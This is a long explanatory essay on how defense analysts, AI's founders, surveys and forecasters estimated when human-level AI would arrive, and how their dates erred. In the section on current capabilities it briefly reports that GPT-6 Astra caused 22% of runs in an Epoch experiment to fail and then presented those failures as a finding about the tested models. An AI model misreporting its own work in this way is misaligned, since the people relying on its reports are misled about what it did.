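# Who estimated when human-level AI would arrive, how they did it, and how they erred

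## What a timeline estimate is and how it can be checked

A timeline estimate is a statement of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a defined level of ability, given as a date, a range or a probability by a date. People were making such estimates for human-level machine intelligence before the field of AI had its name. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge converses with a hidden partner and decides whether it is a machine, and he estimated that by 2000 machines would pass about 30% of the time. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) separates timeline estimates from conditional predictions (if someone builds cheap human-level AI, mass unemployment will follow), plans for building AI, and general claims about the field, such as arguments that AI is impossible.

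Seven communities have regularly estimated when human-level AI would arrive. Defense analysts polled panels of experts to get dates they could plan around. The founders of AI reasoned from what their first programs could do. Futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil estimated when a cheap computer would match the processing power of a brain. Economists have used long records of growth, the frequency of comparable upheavals, and market prices. AI researchers have answered surveys since 1972. Research institutes have modelled how much computation human-level AI would take and when somebody could pay for it. The newest community includes evaluators, who measure what AI systems can do, and scenario writers, who extrapolate from such measurements to describe the coming years.

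### Target, date and method

A timeline estimate consists of a target, a date or probability, and a method for getting from the evidence to the date. Much of the confusion about timelines comes from the target.

"Human-level AI" is a general name for several different targets. The large surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) told respondents that HLMI exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked them to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Hanna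 and Bender quote in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) as one of many definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter one, which requires a commercial system to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Transformative AI is defined by its effect, a change in the economy about as large as the one the industrial revolution caused.

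Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, defined human-level AI as a machine that matches the median paid worker in 95% of occupations, after six months of training or less, at up to 10,000 times the worker's cost. He noted that someone concerned about jobs might prefer a threshold of 70% of occupations at human cost. Changing any of these numbers changes the estimated date.

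How far it changes the date is clear from a survey that Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee report in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They questioned people attending three AI conferences in 2018 about the share of paid human tasks that AI could automate. The median respondent gave even odds of reaching 90% of tasks in 25 years, and of reaching 99% in 50 years. So the same group, in the same survey, had a date of about 2043 and a date of about 2068, and the whole difference lay in nine percentage points of the target. Two forecasters who name those two years may agree about everything. (An even wider gap separates what surveyed researchers say about automating all tasks from what they say about automating all jobs.)

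The date in a timeline estimate is often shorthand for a spread of probabilities. A median estimate can be the date by which a forecaster gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving, or the middle answer in a group, and writers do not always say which they mean. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of year and probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Both figures are conditional on no major disruption halting science.

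Conditions can do a lot of work. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists, and then in which year, supposing that it happens. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. It is tempting to read 2050 as the even-odds date, but the chance of AGI by then is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Even odds overall need a conditional probability of 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, which the experts' answers place somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (Roughly, because medians from two separate questions do not strictly multiply.)

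The simplest method is informed judgement, in which someone who knows the field names a date without a stated calculation. In expert elicitation, specialists give forecasts in response to structured questioning. In its Delphi form, they answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. Trend extrapolation extends a measured trend until it reaches a level that the forecaster takes to indicate human-level AI. A biological anchor is a quantity from brains or evolution used as an estimate of the computation human-level AI needs. A base rate is the frequency of comparable past events, used as a starting probability.

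The method behind an estimate determines whether a critic can find the mistake. Armstrong and colleagues rate models above bare judgement and recommend identifying hidden assumptions, since the real disagreement tends to lie there. But Muehlhauser found that almost no forecaster gave enough detail for a critic to identify the disputed number. When he did change someone's mind about one part of their reasoning, their overall date rarely changed.

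### Three kinds of checkable forecast

The easiest forecasts to check are those whose dates have passed. The year Turing named passed without a machine that met his standard. Armstrong and colleagues collected a 2011 claim that AIs would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade, which had not happened by 2021. When an old claim is hard to check, the reason is usually its wording. One author forecast an AI "Omega point" for 2040, and readers have to work out from his paper what would count as one before they can judge the forecast.

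Forecasts of near-term milestones can be checked sooner. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about time horizons, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. At 80% success the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8 METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the rise expected over eight months came in under three weeks. An earlier round had a similar result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, and 33% by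 the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though on one quarter's problems from a collection that keeps changing.

Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 when AI could solve a long-standing open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The aggregate answer was 27 years, or 2050. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the seven (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it with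 several checkers the next day. OpenAI had already released an AI-generated solution to another Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

Long-range probabilities are hard to check, and they include most of the estimates people care about. If 2027 ends without HLMI, that will be only weak evidence against the researchers' curve that gave it a 10% chance, because events with a 10% chance fail to happen nine times in ten. A common way to score a probability is to square the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. Separating skill from luck requires averaging scores over forecasts of many events, and the arrival of human-level AI is a single event.

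Readers can test an estimate for consistency before its outcome is known. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the others fixed years and asked for probabilities. The first wording put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Both answers cannot be right, though nobody knows which wording is more accurate.

### Signed error and systematic error

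Once a milestone has arrived, a forecast's signed error is the forecast year minus the actual year, so a positive error means the forecast was too late. The Millennium Prize forecast has an error of 2050 − 2026 = +24 years.

Suppose that two forecasters each date five milestones, with these invented errors, in years:

| Milestone | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | +6 |
| 2 | −5 | +5 |
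| 3 | +2 | +2 |
| 4 | −4 | +4 |
| 5 | +1 | +1 |
| Average size, ignoring sign | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Average with sign | 0 | +3.6 |

A and B are equally inaccurate, but A's errors fall on both sides of the truth, while B's forecasts are all too late. B's error is systematic, which makes it more useful to know about. A reader could improve B's next forecast by moving it about three and a half years earlier, but no similar correction would help with A's.

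A single miss cannot show whether a forecaster tends to err in one direction, because every wrong date is either too early or too late. Even five misses on the same side would happen by luck about one time in sixteen to a forecaster with no such tendency (two directions, each with a chance of one in 32). That calculation assumes the misses are independent. In AI they often are not, because one advance in language models can bring forward a dozen milestones together, and the dozen resulting errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

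The errors we can find also depend on when we check. In December 2026, a forecast that a milestone will arrive in 2050 can be shown wrong only if the milestone has already arrived, because nobody can yet see whether it will arrive after 2050. Someone who collects recent surprises will therefore find forecasts that were too late, while someone who collects old predicted dates that passed without the milestone will find forecasts that were too early. Both collections can be accurate and still misrepresent the group that made the forecasts.

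### What AI can and cannot do in December 2026

Checking these forecasts requires a fixed account of what AI can do now. On problems with checkable answers, the best systems now match or exceed human specialists in some fields. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September: 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics benchmark, and 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. The puzzle score rose to 99.9% when the testers let the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next. Progress has not slowed since. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities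 are improving rapidly*, add that METR is finding these abilities harder to measure as they grow.

The research institute Epoch AI tested whether leading models could do whole jobs by giving them its own staff's regular work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grading the results by the standard it applies to employees. It had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because a model could already do it acceptably most of the time. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, but that Epoch would have sent back or discarded every output. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a finding about the models being tested. In a follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at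 real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six met the employee standard.

Results on paid freelance work are similar but have risen faster. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects that took humans a median of 11.5 hours, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's work. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, which means it still failed on more than four in five. Newer models have come out since, so the best score in December is probably higher.

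Informed people with the same evidence disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived. In September Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, declared that it had, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so. AGI Society points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. A year earlier, Hanna and Bender had complained that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic interests of the people who offer them.

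Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone argued in good faith, though, because a system's generality is separate from its level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else. The Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas, whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they were general even though they were barely articulate. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less reading. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" that. He had it rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It did what he thought would have taken people months,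 but its first version was accurate and joyless, and it did not identify the problem until he complained.

Whether human-level AI has arrived therefore depends on the definition. If generality is enough, AGI is several years old, and by Mollick's definition it is close. HLMI has not arrived, because its definition covers "every task" and the rejected freelance projects are counterexamples. AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's sense has not arrived either, because it requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation and the models still fall short of that standard in office work at Epoch. Forecasts that put HLMI or the Institute's version of AGI before 2026 were too early, and forecasts for later dates are still open.

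## Defense analysts: polling expert panels for planning dates

An early military estimate of when machines would think comes from a group studying the Air Force's future research problems. The psychologist Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, reported the group's view without naming it or explaining how it reached its date. The group thought it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving "of military significance". Licklider used the date in his own proposal that people and computers work as close partners until machines could manage alone. He allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left 15 years to use it (1960 + 5 + 15 = 1980). He did not put much trust in the figure, adding that the 15 years "may be 10 or 500".

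Defense planners need dates for much the same reason, to know how long a project will matter. Gordon and Helmer (1964) wrote *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* at RAND, a California research organization that did much of its work for the Air Force. Governments already plan ten to fifty years ahead when they buy weapon systems, rebuild cities or explore space, and every such plan rests on some expectation about the future, written down or not. Current trends and budgets are a fairly reliable guide to the next few years. Beyond that, planners rely on intuition because they have no tested theory. Gordon and Helmer argued that planners should at least collect these guesses systematically, from people who know the subject.

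This is a modest claim, since it requires only that organized guesses are better than casual ones. Gordon and Helmer also warned readers not to rely too heavily on their published dates.

### The 1964 Delphi study

The analysts collected the guesses using the Delphi method. RAND had designed its anonymous rounds to give forceful or famous panelists less influence on the others.

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of these respondents worked for RAND, which ran the study, 35 as employees and seven as consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and an average of 14.5 people returned each one. With so few people, two or three joining or leaving can move the median by years.

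In the first round, the science panel's members listed inventions that they thought the world needed and could have within 50 years, and Gordon and Helmer reduced the lists to 49 items. In the second round, the members estimated the probability that each item would arrive in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to calculate the year by which each person gave the item an even chance. They then took the median of those years and the quartiles, the dates that cut off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers.

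The panel already agreed reasonably well on ten items. Gordon and Helmer picked 17 of the other 39 for a third round, in which they told the panel how closely its members agreed and asked anyone whose date was unusually early or late to explain why. In the fourth round they shared the minority's reasons with the panel.

One of the items was about drugs that change personality:

| Round | What the question asked about | Median | Middle half of the answers |
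|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Popular use of personality-control drugs | 2050 | 1984–2050 |
| 3 | Widespread, socially accepted use of nonnarcotic drugs with specific psychological effects | 2000 | 1980–2033 |
| 4 | The same, excluding alcohol, for specific changes in personality | 1983 | 1980–2000 |

The median moved 67 years in about four months. Argument cannot explain the last part of that move, when the median became 17 years earlier, because the only reasons Gordon and Helmer passed on in the fourth round were for a later date. The minority thought the drugs would take 50 years or more, since research had barely begun and public hostility would slow it. The question and the panel's membership had also changed each time. Gordon and Helmer guessed that the sharper wording had narrowed the range of answers, but they were less sure that it had moved the median. The final forecast may have been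 right, since tranquilizers were in wide use by 1983, but that depends on whether calming people counts as changing their personality.

Most of the repeated questions showed the same narrowing. The final gap between the quartiles was typically five-eighths of the original one, though on the automation panel it was nearer three-quarters. A narrower gap can mean that people have learned something, but it can also mean that they are answering a clearer question, that the dissenters have dropped out, or that everyone has moved toward the number printed on the form. The 1964 results cannot separate these explanations because, as Gordon and Helmer acknowledged, panel membership had fluctuated considerably, they had worded many of the questions ambiguously ("perhaps even a majority"), and they had not pressed dissenters hard enough for their reasons.

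### What the automation panel expected

One question to the automation panel came close to asking about human-level AI. It first asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced this with a milestone that people could check, a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. In the last round they added that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. Some members expected such a machine within 20 years because they thought researchers would have solved problems such as general pattern recognition by then.

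Between the third and fourth rounds, the median answer moved from 1995 to 1990, and the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000. Gordon and Helmer presented the item as a success for careful wording and wrote that the figures "speak for themselves".

The figures show agreement, but the panel's final range ended more than 20 years too early. No computer could take an ordinary printed question with a diagram and reason its way to an answer until the 2020s. The third-round range had extended that far, and the members who had answered 2025 or later were about right, but the panel moved away from their answers in the last round.

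Reading 1990 as only an even-odds date does not explain the automation panel's error. Several of the panels also gave a year by which they were 90% confident, typically 1.8 times as far in the future as the even-odds year. By that ratio, the automation panel would have been 90% confident of its high-IQ machine by about 2011 (1964 + 1.8 × 26), which was still too early.

The panel's other AI items appear below. Gordon and Helmer listed them by median date, so where they gave a range instead of a median, the item's median falls between the nearest medians given before and after it.

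| Item | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Office automation displaces 25% of the work force | 1974–1979 | Did not happen in the 1970s |
| Automatic translator with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Fairly dependable from about 2016, with neural networks |
| Widespread automatic decision-making in management and national planning | 1979 | Too vague to score |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–1990 | Narrow programs by the 1980s, general chatbots in the 2020s |
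| Widespread robot services, including household servants | 1979–1990 | Not by December 2026, apart from vacuum cleaners and other simple machines |
| Machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 2020s |
| Automated highways and self-driving cars | 1990–2010 | Driverless taxis in a few cities from 2020 |

Of these forecasts, the panel did best on medical diagnosis, if a program that works in one narrow field counts. A minority had objected that doctors could not express some symptoms as numbers, and that somebody would have to keep revising the rules because bacteria and viruses adapt. The panel's forecast was around 40 years too early for translation and more than 30 years too early for the IQ machine.

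RAND's own look back at the study, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), counts translators and artificial organs among the forecasts that came true, and gravity control among the misses. The list is informal and ignores the predicted dates, so a translator that arrives forty years late still counts as a correct forecast. This makes the panels look more accurate than they were.

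The panels also predicted some developments outside AI too early. Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' medians into a picture of 1984 that included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. The population forecast, however, was too late. It was for about 8 billion people in 2100, and the actual population passed that figure in 2022, an error of +78 years. Moving every date later to correct for the panels' optimism would have made that forecast worse.

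For planners the dates were a means to an end, and the automation panel also discussed what to do about them. Almost all its members thought unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. They had most faith in new kinds of jobs and in retraining, and least in laws to protect household and service jobs from machines. Gordon and Helmer themselves were surprised that the respondents talked of using computers as "colleagues". (RAND did not have a house view on AI: in 1965 it published the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on the claims of the field's founders.)

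### What feedback does to a group's answers

RAND staff soon began testing whether Delphi made groups more accurate. They could not wait decades to check forecasts, so they mostly used questions with known answers, such as facts from an almanac.

*Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) described an experiment in which 23 people answered 20 such questions, saw the group's answers and then revised their own. Another 11 people reconsidered their answers with no feedback and no reminder of what they had first said. On all but two questions this second group converged about as much as the first, and its revised answers were just as accurate. Much of the apparent group agreement may therefore come from individuals reconsidering their answers. Feedback did have some effect. The middle half of the new answers lay inside the old range on all 20 questions in the group that received feedback, but on only 13 in the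 other group.

In a further experiment, the answers were more accurate in the second round than in the fourth. Dalkey could not tell whether the participants were tired or had run out of useful information. He also admitted that he knew of no case in which anyone had explicitly used Delphi to support a specific policy decision, even though planning was the method's whole justification.

The larger series of experiments in Dalkey's *The Delphi Method* (1969) asked students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. After feedback, the group's median improved on 89 questions, got worse on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so 64% of the changes were improvements.

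Dalkey could explain part of the improvement because people who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than people who changed them. In a made-up example, the true answer is 100, half the group averages 90, and the other half averages 50, so the whole group averages 70. If the first half keeps its answers and the second half moves to 70, the group's average rises to 80, which is closer to the truth even though nobody has learned a new fact. This effect left a significant amount of the improvement unexplained. Dalkey also found signs that people moved toward the true answer, as if they had remembered something useful, but they moved much more strongly toward the group's median.

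In the first round, groups with more scattered answers were also further from the truth, roughly in proportion, so the scatter was a rough guide to the error. After feedback, the scatter shrank faster than the error did, and Dalkey concluded that there had been "too much convergence". A planner who sees only the last round's narrow range will therefore be more confident than the group's knowledge justifies.

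Even the 64% probably does not carry over to forecasts of machine intelligence. The answers improved partly because the students who held to their estimates knew more than the others about subjects such as Africa or telephones. In 1964 nobody had built anything like a machine that could pass an IQ test, so there was little reason to expect the most stubborn panelists to know best how long it would take.

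By the early 1970s companies and governments in several countries were using Delphi, and in 1973 AI researchers took part in a Delphi survey. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, wanted institutions to stop using Delphi until somebody had validated it. RAND, where the method was developed, published his critique, and the Air Force paid for it. Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and objected that only the first round collects independent opinions. Once people know what the others have said, their answers are correlated, and the usual statistics for independent samples no longer apply. He also found that organizers seldom established what made their panelists experts, and he cited considerable evidence that experts' answers often look no different from laymen's.

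Sackman's main complaint was that hardly anyone checked the forecasts against events. Gordon and Helmer had reported only medians and quartiles. Sackman wrote that going from a summary of opinions to a statement about the future was "strictly an act of faith". He took an example from economics, where forecasts are easy to check. Eight sets of expert forecasts of American national output between 1953 and 1963 had missed by $10 billion on average. Assuming that each year's increase would match the previous year's would have given an error of $12 billion.

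Sackman judged Delphi by professional standards for psychological tests, which forecasts of one-off events decades away could never fully meet. He conceded that he had only suggested, not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable, and he did not compare Delphi with rival forecasting methods. He preferred questionnaires designed by trained social scientists. These would have dealt with the ambiguous wording that troubled Gordon and Helmer, but would not have helped respondents know when machines would think. His case on convergence is strong, though, and Dalkey's own experiments support it.

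### Strategic Computing and the Defense Science Board

Planners can also change a date by spending money. Gordon and Helmer asked their weapons panel when each system would be ready under existing policy, and when it would be ready with a crash program. For more than half the systems, the panel thought a crash program would at least halve the wait. If so, a forecast that does not specify the budget is partly a forecast of how much the planners themselves will spend.

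One panelist had raised the related worry that publishing a forecast could change the outcome. Gordon and Helmer replied with a mathematical argument. Let f(x) be the probability of an event after someone announces that its probability is x. f(x) rises with x if the announcement encourages people to bring the event about, and falls if it prompts them to prevent it. A forecast x₀ is consistent if f(x₀) = x₀, so that the probability is still correct after the announcement. At least one such forecast exists if f has no sudden jumps.

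In an invented case, governments try harder to avoid a war the more likely it looks, so if a forecaster announces a probability x, the actual probability of war becomes f(x) = 0.6 − 0.5x. The forecaster should announce 40%, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. This proves that an honest forecast is possible, but it helps less when the forecaster doesn't know f, as is usually the case.

In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research, started a program called Strategic Computing to advance machine intelligence. Its goals were new chip materials, computers with many processors working in parallel, and intelligent software. Three projects were meant to drive this development: a self-driving land vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system for planning battles at sea and in the air.

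That same year the Pentagon asked a task force from defense, industry and universities, led by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, what the armed forces could do with such technology. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), came out in January 1985. The task force supported the DARPA program but cautioned against assuming that anyone knew exactly how to give a vehicle adequate vision or make a computer follow a pilot's ordinary speech. Researchers could solve only simplified versions of these problems. The task force expected faster hardware to help, but it thought machine intelligence itself would be the slowest part of the work.

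The task force illustrated the gap between laboratory and combat systems with rough numbers for an expert system, a program that applies a human specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. A laboratory demonstration might use 100 rules and a database of 10,000 items, and take a day to respond. A combat system would need 10,000 rules and ten million items, and would have to respond in a second. Until recently each rule had cost about $1,000 to build, so 10,000 rules would cost $10 million at that price.

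The Air Force group's estimate was too early. Four years after the date Licklider had cited, the Defense Science Board described existing techniques as "barely adequate today to solve the most simply structured military problems". Gordon and Helmer's panels were also too optimistic, as they expected ground forces to have "a highly automated tactical capability" in 1984.

The task force was more perceptive about the obstacles. It suggested that expert systems for complex problems might not be worth their cost until people learned to automate collecting knowledge from books and journals, but it gave no date for this. Language models eventually did something similar, though they learn statistical patterns instead of using written-out rules.

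The task force gave no group estimate for machine intelligence. Its members agreed on the importance of the work and disagreed mainly about when the applications would arrive. Some worried that optimistic dates would distort the next decade's weapons purchases, and the task force traced part of the controversy to the "uninhibited promises" in AI's past. A Delphi exercise would have reduced their disagreement to a median and a pair of quartiles. Lederberg instead had the members put their conflicting views into signed appendices, each with a notice that it did not represent a consensus. Charles Fowler, who chaired the Defense Science Board, called the wide divergence of views on the rate of progress one of the report's useful features and advised the under secretary of defense to read at least several of the appendices.

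## AI's founders: reasoning from the first working programs

The founders of AI judged how far they were from thinking machines by what their own first programs could do, whereas the defense analysts had asked other people. The field took its name from a 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College. The organizers wanted machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. *Symbols versus Cybernetics* recounts that they thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one such problem in a single summer, but the meeting produced no such advance.

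They still had a good argument for optimism. By 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had a program, the Logic Theorist, that found proofs of theorems in logic, work that most people would have called creative. Another program played respectable checkers. Licklider reported in 1960 that a plane geometry program worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes.

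A few principles seemed to cover all of this. Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, compared the current situation with the goal, looked for an action that would reduce the difference, and set up smaller goals along the way. *This Could Be Important* ("Allen Newell") says the two programs worked well enough to confirm a belief as old as Aristotle, that reasoning is the glory of human intelligence. Hardware was improving too. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was "almost certain" that circuits would shrink within a decade about as much as they had when transistors replaced vacuum tubes (Muehlhauser 2016).

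Programs only a few years old were doing work that had seemed to need human intelligence. Their methods did not look specific to any subject, and computers were about to get much better. Anyone in 1957 who doubted that continuing this work would lead to human-level AI had to explain which part of thinking programs could not reproduce, and why, which was hard to do at the time.

### Turing's billion digits

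Turing made his forecast before any of these programs existed, and he supported it with more arithmetic than his successors did. Turing (1950) expected that by 2000, machines with a memory of a billion binary digits (125 megabytes) would pass a five-minute test he called the imitation game.

Turing began with the brain's memory capacity, which estimates put at 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favored the low end and thought that most of it stored visual impressions, so a billion digits should be enough to play the imitation game, "at any rate against a blind man". (He put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at two billion.) Engineers could already have built a memory of ten million digits, so capacity had to grow a hundredfold. He thought that machines probably did not need to be any faster, because parts of existing ones worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

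That left the programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate:

60 people × 1,000 digits a day × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 billion digits

Sixty programmers could therefore fill the memory by 2000 if they worked every day and, as Turing put it, "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Turing chose the fifty years first and then worked out how many programmers the job would take, so the date does not come from the calculation. With 120 programmers, the job would have taken only 25 years. The calculation suggests that a team of ordinary size could do the job, provided the programmers know what to write. Turing wanted a faster method, and suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it with rewards, punishments and instruction in language.

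Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". His hardware forecast was good, since ordinary home computers had about 125 megabytes of memory by 2000. Language models did well at five-minute versions of the imitation game only in the mid-2020s, about 25 years late, and they stored thousands of times more digits than he had allowed for. Their ability came from training, as he had hoped, rather than from sixty people writing the whole program by hand.

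### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

On November 14, 1957, Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He had prepared the talk with Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Operations research uses mathematics to plan things like production schedules. It worked on well-structured problems, those with a numerical goal and a known, practical procedure for reaching it. Most of an executive's important decisions aren't well structured. Drafting a sick-leave policy means finding words rather than numbers, and nobody can say exactly what makes a school system good. In many other cases the goal is clear but no practical procedure exists.

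Simon and Newell thought computers could now tackle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that direct a search toward promising possibilities without guaranteeing an answer. They were extrapolating from a short record. They based their confidence on "research of the past three years", in a passage quoted by Myers in *The Impact of Computers of Management*. Their evidence, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), included the Logic Theorist, another program that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, a third that designed small electric motors, and a computer in Illinois that composed music in the style of Palestrina. They conceded that such programs were "still very few", then made four predictions for the next ten years.

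| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 | −30 years |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, in 1996; AI proofs of famous conjectures came in 2026 | −29 to −59 years |
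| Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | Programs imitating Bach had convinced some listeners by the 1990s, but there is no agreed date | Cannot be scored |
| Most theories in psychology are computer programs, or statements about them | Has not happened | At least −59 years |

The chess prediction is the fairest one to check, because the winner of a game is clear. It came true after 40 years instead of ten. The lecture's largest claim was that machines would eventually handle the whole range of problems to which people apply their minds, and the only date given for it was "a visible future".

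The mathematician Richard Bellman criticized the lecture, calling it "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining what those words meant. In an exchange that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, Simon and Newell replied that they meant the words literally, exactly as they apply to people.

In his best-known forecast, from 1960, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be technically capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because the surrounding passage is about comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do the job at which they are relatively best. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or settle two complaints, while a person can process five invoices or settle one complaint. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to settle one complaint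 it could process 50 invoices, whereas the person could process only five, so the person should handle the complaints. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involved rough terrain, flexible handling of objects, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service.

*Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) argues that Simon's predictions about the division of labor held up remarkably well. They still seem sound, and they show that Simon did not expect mass unemployment. They are much weaker support for his technical claim, because people can keep a comparative advantage in some work even when machines are better at everything. That claim is weaker than HLMI only because it does not require machines to be better or cheaper than people. It was wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1980, and it would still be wrong for 2026.

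### Minsky's generation and Good's moving date

Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organizers, acknowledged in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) how little existed: a few machines that proved undistinguished theorems, occasionally beat their designers at games, or told hand-printed letters apart. He still believed that intelligent machines would strongly influence the coming era and might dominate it. He declined to guess about the future in that paper, but elsewhere in 1961 he did: "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He was 33 at the time and died in 2016, but the forecast is nearly impossible to score because he said only that machines "may" surpass us.

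Minsky made a firmer forecast in 1967. Muehlhauser quotes him as "convinced" that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his forecast should have come true between 1992 and 1997.

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Turing, gave explicit dates four times. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) estimated the time to "a really useful" artificial brain as 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 13 and 30 years. This assumed that someone would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. The main argument against his estimate was that the human cortex has about five billion nerve cells. In its favor, he thought electronic parts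 might be a million times faster than nerve cells within ten years, and that engineers could select good designs intelligently, whereas evolution had been blind and wasteful. Once a machine could design a better one, he expected an "explosion", after which all the problems of science would be left to machines.

| Year of forecast | What Good was dating | His date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1979 (range 1972–1989) |
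| 1962 | A machine that designs better machines, causing an explosion in science | 1978, at a cost of about $500 million |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at all intellectual activities | More probable than not by 2000 |
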